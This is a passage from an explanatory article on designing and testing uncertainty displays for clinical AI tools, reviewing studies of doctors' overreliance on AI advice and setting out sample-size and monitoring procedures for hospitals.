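The formats did differ in how strongly they suggested danger. Participants thought the traffic-light colours represented danger particularly well, and they associated the fog with danger more than they did the blurred icons, perhaps because the fog's darkest edge marked the lowest confidence. If a hospital put a red icon beside "pneumonia, 60%", a doctor could reasonably take it to mean the patient is very ill, when it means the software is unsure.

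Text is the safest default. It did as well as the pictures, participants found it a more intuitive sign of uncertainty than the blurred or transparent icons, and it can include a reason for the uncertainty. Two confidence levels may also be enough, since "medium" didn't have consistently different effects from "high".

The width of the band also matters. The top of a band that covers the middle 50% of outcomes touches the limit when the chance of exceeding it is 25%. Someone who switched off whenever the band rose above the limit would have made the best choice at every level in the experiment. With a 95% band, the same habit would mean switching off at any risk above 2.5%. Earlier research described in the paper found more cautious choices with 95% bands. A designer who chooses a band width by statistical convention may therefore unintentionally set the level of risk at which a doctor treats.

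All the participants in these experiments were members of the public. In an earlier study with a similar task, experienced grid operators responded to different formats much as non-experts did, but tolerated far less risk.

### Marking the doubtful step or word

LLMs present a different design problem, because one answer can contain several claims that differ in certainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested displays that mark uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. A mark shows which part of the answer is doubtful, but not whether the cause is a missing fact, an ambiguous question or a gap in the model's training.

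The 192 participants had university degrees and no medical occupation. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an LLM that was right on four of them. They could follow links in its answers or search the web. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- a bar with one score for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
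- the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and darker red for greater uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

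Marking words significantly raised overall agreement with the LLM, from 67.4% to 73.0%. By these figures, people accepted about six points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. A table in the paper gives slightly different percentages, with a smaller gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers when words were marked (30 points) than when no uncertainty was shown (35 points). Neither set of figures suggests that the marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

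Surprisingly, displaying doubt made people agree more, possibly because most words in an answer have little or no shading and readers take the unshaded ones as confirmed. The shading was based on the probability of each word, which can be low just because the LLM could have used a synonym. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

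The diagram of steps didn't change agreement much, but participants who saw it checked outside sources less. They clicked links at an average rate of 0.318 per question, compared with 0.557 for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web at a rate of 0.247, compared with 0.342. They were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have inspected the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

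People who saw the diagram did more of their remaining checking when the LLM was wrong. They clicked links nearly twice as often as when it was right, and searched the web about twice as often. Among people who saw marked words or no uncertainty, checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Checking more when the LLM was wrong didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard for people without medical training even after they had looked something up.

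The exact click rates are doubtful because the paper's text and table disagree. For the diagram group, the text gives 0.118 when the LLM was right and 0.204 when it was wrong, while the table gives 0.202 and 0.366. The table's figures fit the overall rate of 0.318 better. The text describes the numbers as the share of questions on which someone clicked, but one of the table's ranges extends beyond 100%, so they may be average clicks per question. Both sets of figures show more clicking when the LLM was wrong.

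The experiment can't separate the effects of location and design, because the three displays differed in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty as well as in how they drew it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, because each level of detail needs its own method. But a simple list of steps with scores might not have discouraged checking the way the elaborate diagram did. The scores also came from methods that are often overconfident, and a display can't direct people to errors that its scores don't reflect.

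Suppose an LLM advises a doctor to "start antibiotics within an hour", and the screen marks that step as 50% certain. The doctor knows which step to doubt but not what to check. If the screen instead said "The guideline gives this time limit for septic shock, and this patient has no recorded blood pressure", the doctor would need longer to read it but would know to measure the patient's blood pressure.

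### SepsisLab and the value of the next test

Some clinical designs start from what the doctor could do next. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians who had used a commercial module that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. All six ignored it. One estimated that in the emergency department the module was usually three to four hours behind the staff. Another said "it has not proved helpful to what we do next".

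The commercial module showed how much each factor had contributed to the score, but this breakdown was deep in its menus, and only one of the six knew about it.

The researchers built a prototype called SepsisLab, which predicts a patient's risk for the next four hours and draws a band around it. A patient who has just arrived may have no test results, so the software ranks the missing tests by how much each would narrow the band:

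1. It fills in plausible values for all the missing tests many times, runs the model on each version and measures how widely the predictions spread. Call this spread *U*.
2. It pretends that the result of one missing test, *i*, has come back, and measures the spread again while still varying the others. It repeats this for 500 plausible results and averages the spreads to get *U*ᵢ.
3. It ranks the tests by *U* − *U*ᵢ and recommends the top five.

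The chest patient can serve as a small example. Suppose that her temperature and a blood marker of infection are both missing, that each is equally likely to be high or normal, and that neither makes the other more likely. The software would give these probabilities of pneumonia:

| | Marker high | Marker normal |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 95% | 75% |
| No fever | 45% | 25% |

The four values average 60%, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 27 percentage points. If the doctor learns her temperature, only the marker remains uncertain and the spread falls to 10 points. If he learns the marker instead, the spread falls only to 25. The software would therefore put her temperature first.

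A clinician using SepsisLab can select a missing test and see the risk curve and its uncertainty band redrawn as if the result had come back. A narrower band shows that the test is worth considering, but unlike a statement such as "85% with a fever and 35% without", a single redrawn curve can't show what each result would mean.

The test with the widest spread also may not be the most useful one. If the doctor would give antibiotics at any probability above 30%, neither result alone would change his decision, since the lowest probability after one test is 35%. The ranking also leaves out cost, discomfort and delay. A blood culture, the standard test for sepsis, takes at least eight hours.

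The band covers only the uncertainty from missing tests. For the patient with the curved spine, every test result could come back and narrow the band around the wrong diagnosis. A designer should therefore label it "uncertainty from missing tests", so that doctors don't take a narrow band as a sign that the model is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on past hospital records. They measured how often the model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. This happened 79% of the time with all laboratory results hidden, 89% when the model was given the 9.6% of results it had recommended obtaining, and 90% with all of them. A small share of the tests provided nearly all of the benefit, but the comparison doesn't include the same number of tests chosen at random or by a doctor, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the ranking.

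The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on ten patients' records, in sessions of about half an hour. All of them liked the test recommendations, and some felt less like they were competing with the software. One warned against "giving too much information at once" and suggested showing it in steps. But the researchers had designed the prototype around these clinicians' complaints, and didn't measure whether anyone diagnosed sepsis more accurately or ordered better tests.

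If the model recommended certain tests, one physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." This reaction is a little worrying because a doctor who would never accept "sepsis, 80%" without examining the patient might order whatever tests the software recommends without scrutiny, since a blood test seems harmless. A hospital that installs such a display should count unnecessary tests as well as missed diagnoses.

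The researchers chose a shaded band partly because earlier studies found that people trust bands. They acknowledge that other formats lead to more accurate judgements of risk, but say they wanted to show relative risk rather than precise values. For a display that should help doctors catch errors, accuracy would be a better reason than trust to choose a format.

### Giving the reason and the next step

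None of these studies compared a display that separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with one that shows only their total, so a hospital that displayed a separate bar for each would be guessing about the effect. The experiments better support describing the uncertainty in words and saying whether more information would help. The professionals used that information when deciding whether to wait, while the circuit operators had only a grade and made worse choices with it.

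For the patient whose models disagree, the screen could show:

> **Pneumonia, 60%.** Three models give pneumonia a very high probability and two give it a very low one. More blood tests are unlikely to settle this. Ask a radiologist to read the image.

The sentence about blood tests is useful because it gives the doctor a reason not to wait for them. The developer can support it by rerunning the models with plausible results, as SepsisLab does. But the sentence can cover only tests that the models take as inputs. A heart ultrasound might settle the question in minutes, but models that don't take ultrasound results as inputs can't estimate what one would show.

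## How to assemble the display and test it

Alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties all need room on the same screen, and the doctor has limited time to read it. The first screen should show only items that could change what the doctor does for this patient, and everything else can open on request.

### A complete display for the chest patient

The image appears first, with one question: "What is the most likely cause?" The doctor taps a diagnosis or "can't tell". The software's result then appears beside his answer:

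> **Pneumonia 60%. Pulmonary oedema 25%. Other causes 15%.**
>
> **Dangerous and hard to see on this image:** a blood clot in the lung.
>
> **Why pneumonia:** a shadow in the right lung only. Oedema usually affects both lungs.
>
> **The earlier image is two years old.** The shadow may not be new. [Find a later image]
>
> **No temperature on record.** Pneumonia would be 85% with a fever and 35% without. [Enter a temperature]
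>
> **To tell pneumonia from oedema:** check her legs for swelling, or order a heart ultrasound. [Order an ultrasound]

This is about 90 words, which takes a little over 20 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Each item supports an action:

| Item | When it appears | What the doctor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| His own diagnosis | Before the result | Compare it with the software's |
| Ranked diagnoses | First screen | Weigh antibiotics against the risk of giving fluids |
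| Dangerous condition | First screen | Decide whether to scan the lung arteries |
| Age of the earlier image | First screen | Look for a newer one |
| Missing temperature | First screen | Take it before deciding on antibiotics |
| Tests that separate the diagnoses | First screen | Examine her legs or order the ultrasound |
| Evidence for and against each diagnosis | On request | Challenge a diagnosis he doubts |
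| Guideline passage, with its date | Beside any treatment advice | Check that its conditions apply to her |
| Model version, training data and full trace | On request | Report a fault or investigate an error later |

The diagnoses come first because the doctor needs them to understand the warnings. Each warning sits next to the button that deals with it. The screen has no overall confidence label and no traffic-light colours, because both can mislead.

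Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on displays that adapt to the AI's confidence, for example by explaining alternatives only when confidence falls below a threshold. That would save reading time, but it would hide the alternatives whenever the AI was wrong but its confidence was high.

The screen should be different for the patient with the curved spine. If the software detects the mismatch, it should leave out the percentages and show only this message: "This patient differs from those the software learned from. Ask a radiologist to read the image."

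### Asking for the doctor's answer first

The opening question is the most debatable part of this design, because it costs time and the evidence that it helps is mixed.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 members of the public solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw its recommendation at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Half the participants also had clocks on the screen, including one showing a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

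| | Advice at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong or second-best answer, no clocks | 41% | 36% |
| Gave the AI's wrong or second-best answer, with clocks | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, with clocks | 41 | 55 |

The two arrangements did not differ significantly without clocks. With clocks, answering first took 14 seconds longer and reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points. It helped people catch the AI's errors, but overall scores were about the same (76% against 74%).

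Doctors did at least as well when the AI gave its analysis first in a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. The AI-first group scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Jackson and colleagues also found one study of the order of advice, in which clinicians performed better when the AI's recommendation came first.

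These medical results don't show which order catches more errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored well above physicians without it, so the higher scores may just reflect deference to the AI. The researchers did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

Radiologists already use both orders. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* describes "concurrent" reading, in which the radiologist sees the AI's results while interpreting the scan, and "second" reading, in which the radiologist sees them only afterwards. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, reports that second reading found about two percentage points more of the nodules than concurrent reading in the two studies that compared them. Second reading also lengthened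 reporting time, while concurrent reading shortened it.

If a display is meant to catch errors, asking the doctor first is probably better when the doctor has time. Answering should take one tap, and the hospital should drop the question where seconds matter.

The software must also produce its result before it receives the doctor's answer. Otherwise it may repeat the doctor's own idea, and the doctor may take that for confirmation. Everett and colleagues instructed their assistant to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's "independent" list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

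Bad input can also make the output worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models. Misleading notes from a clinician made every model less likely to include the right diagnosis in its top three, while expert notes made every model more likely to include it. An LLM could therefore run twice, once without the clinician's notes and once with them, and the display should label each result accordingly.

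### Time pressure and experience

In an earlier version of the puzzle experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it was switched off. A doctor who has rushed through ten patients may also rush the eleventh, even if the waiting room is empty by then.

Professionals also rely more on AI when they are hurried. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

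In about 7% of the assisted estimates, the AI's error led an expert to abandon an answer that had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold. The countdown didn't change that rate, but the experts' estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. There were only 19 such cases in each condition. Across all the images, the experts moved 54% of the way towards the AI's figure with the countdown and 48% without, on a measure similar to weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown.

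Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
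| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between these groups. Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even larger difference. When the AI was wrong, none of the trainees' diagnoses were right, while two-thirds of the fully trained clinicians' were. But the study had only 21 participants, and these figures come from about ten decisions.

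Other evidence is less consistent. Jackson and colleagues' review included 11 studies that examined whether expertise affects what clinicians do with advice. Four found that experts followed it less often, and seven found no clear relationship. A hospital should test trainees and senior doctors together but report their results separately.

### Studies that combine the elements

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) combines alternatives with uncertainty. Its 290 participants, in five groups, judged whether a theme was present in a text. The first group had no AI, and the second saw only the AI's recommendation. The third also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. The fourth could explore alternative interpretations, and the fifth explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The study can compare these conditions, but it can't separate the effects of the explanation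 and the uncertainty because the third group received them together.

The experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues combined uncertainty with sources. Every group had access to the sources, so the experiments tested the effect of adding uncertainty to a display with provenance, but not the effect of provenance itself. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked sources less, which suggests that adding one element to a display can reduce the use of another.

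None of these studies tested alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties together, and perhaps no published experiment has. A hospital that installs the complete display would have to test it.

### A test procedure

1. Recruit the people who will use the display, and assign them to groups at random.
2. Choose past patients whose diagnosis later tests confirmed, and show the software's own outputs, including its real errors.
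3. Recreate the working conditions, with a queue of patients and a realistic time limit.
4. Give the comparison group the same answers with a single calibrated score.
5. Test each element separately as well as the complete display.
6. Before the first session, write down the measures, the analysis and the results that would lead the hospital to reject the display.

Either every group should answer before seeing the advice, or none should. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of the panels with the effect of answering first.

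Real errors are better than invented ones because they include the confident mistakes and unusual patients that the doctors will meet. The number to include is a compromise. If the software is wrong for one patient in 20, each doctor would have to read 200 cases to see ten errors. Raising the error rate to one in five cuts that to 50 cases, but doctors who see errors that often may become more alert than they would be on a ward. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which planted wrong recommendations in a test of emergency decisions, also needed enough errors to measure overreliance without making clinicians distrust the system.

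Their experiment is also a good model for making the test realistic. Thirty-five clinicians listened to a voiceover of each case while the display added each fact as the narrator mentioned it. The chest test would also need working buttons. A doctor who clicks "Enter a temperature" should get the patient's real temperature, because the display is supposed to help by prompting such checks.

The test should include a few cases without advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) withheld the AI's advice from each of 228 physicians on one randomly chosen case. The physicians selected the best treatment in only 47% of these unaided decisions. When cases are that hard, a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation may well choose another wrong treatment.

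The main measure should be the share of wrong outputs that doctors reject, alongside the share of right outputs that they accept. The hospital should also record final decisions, time, checks and referrals to a radiologist. It must choose the main measure in advance, because someone who chose it afterwards could report the same experiment as a success or a failure. In Rosbach's experiment, the AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown. But a laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and when experts followed the AI across that threshold, their estimates moved to the correct side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

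### How many doctors the test needs

Suppose doctors with a single score reject 40% of wrong outputs, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of finding a real improvement of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm on a two-sided test. The number of independent wrong-advice trials in each group is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

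The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

Ten trials by one doctor are not independent, because some doctors accept nearly everything and others are suspicious by habit. If the correlation between one doctor's trials is 0.2, the hospital has to multiply the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. That makes 476 trials per group, or about 48 doctors doing ten each.

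Giving each doctor more cases has a limited effect on the group size needed. Doubling the wrong outputs to 20 per doctor reduces the group only to 41, and no number of cases would bring it below 34. The hospital should also draw the errors from a pool of more than ten images, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual patients.

A test with five groups (a single score, each of the three elements alone, and all three together) would need 240 doctors. The median study in Jackson and colleagues' review had 86 participants, so most hospitals would need partners. A smaller design assigns 12 doctors to each of the eight possible combinations of the three elements, for a total of 96. Each element is then present for 48 doctors and absent for 48. But this works well only if the elements don't change each other's effects, and 12 doctors per combination are too few to check that. Correcting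 for three separate comparisons would raise the total from 96 to about 128.

A test of this size could also miss serious harm. With 48 doctors per group and 40 correct outputs per doctor, it can detect a fall in acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 80%, but it can't reliably detect a fall to 85%. In 100 cases with 20 AI errors, raising rejection of wrong advice from 40% to 55% catches three more errors, but if acceptance of correct advice falls by five points, doctors reject four more correct answers. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a fall it can tolerate, and recruit enough doctors to rule out a larger one.

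### Signs of failure and what to do about them

**Acceptance rises for right and wrong advice alike.** This happened in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician had been wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, they resisted its answer only 35% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 92% without one. (The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they were already persuaded.)

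The remedy is to replace the panel that persuades people with something they can check. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words did not. The software could also ask questions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones. For the chest patient, the screen could ask, "What would you expect to see if this were her heart?"

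A drop in source checks is harmless if doctors have already read the relevant passage on the screen and still reject as many wrong outputs. If they reject fewer, the new panel has probably replaced checking. The hospital can then shorten the panel or move it behind a click, and put the source itself on the first screen. It should also ask doctors why they didn't check, as Villavicencio and colleagues did in their closing questionnaire, because a link that takes 30 seconds to load needs a different fix from one that nobody noticed.

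**If doctors send every case to a radiologist**, the display may be warning about too many patients. Suppose the software is wrong for 20% of all patients and for six of the 30 (also 20%) whose earlier image is old. The old-image warning then doesn't help identify errors, so it shouldn't be a reason for referral, though it can still prompt someone to look for a newer image. The hospital should show "Ask a radiologist" only for warnings that predict errors among its own patients, and set the threshold according to how many images its radiologists can read.

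**The gains fade with use.** A one-hour test can't detect this, so the hospital should repeat it after a few months with the same doctors and new cases, again including some cases without advice. If the doctors still perform as well without advice but reject fewer wrong outputs, they have probably stopped reading the warnings, and removing the least useful ones may help. If they also perform worse without advice, they may be losing the skill, which Ibrahim and colleagues identify as a risk of long-term dependence on AI. Those doctors need regular practice without the software, with prompt feedback.

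Some people may need a different display from the start. In the puzzle experiment, participants who overrelied on the AI in the first half usually did so again in the second. In an exploratory analysis of participants under time pressure, having to answer first raised the overreliers' scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% but made little difference to other participants' scores. A hospital could require an initial answer only from doctors who accept nearly all of the AI's suggestions.

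### Monitoring after release

A hospital can't rely on its doctors to notice that the software has started making mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

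They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would be expected to recover, so anyone who looked only at recoveries would think the labels were right.

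Hospital records can mislead in the same way. If the software reports pneumonia and the doctor never examines the patient's heart, the record will say "pneumonia" whether or not the patient had it. Counting how often the recorded diagnosis matches the software's would then make the software look more accurate than it is.

The hospital should therefore select some patients at random each month, regardless of the software's output, and have a radiologist read their images without seeing that output or the first doctor's diagnosis. If the radiologist can't tell from the images, later tests may provide the answer.

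Each patient's provenance record should also include the doctor's first answer, what he opened or corrected on the screen, and how long he took. The first answer is particularly useful because it lets the hospital count how often the software led the doctor to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one, or a wrong one to a right one.

With 100 blind readings a month and an error rate of 20%, the hospital would find about 20 wrong outputs each month. If doctors had rejected 55% of them, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to show a decline in the rejection rate. After six months, the margin would be about nine points. The hospital has data on acceptance, checks, time and referrals for every patient, so it can review those weekly and investigate any sudden change.

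It should report the results separately for trainees, for each scanner and for patients unlike those in the training data. Each new model version needs testing before release, because it may make different errors and produce different warnings. The hospital should also decide in advance when to withdraw the display. If doctors reject no more wrong outputs than the single-score group did in the original test, the extra panels are taking up their time without helping them catch more errors, and the hospital should remove the panels until it finds out why.
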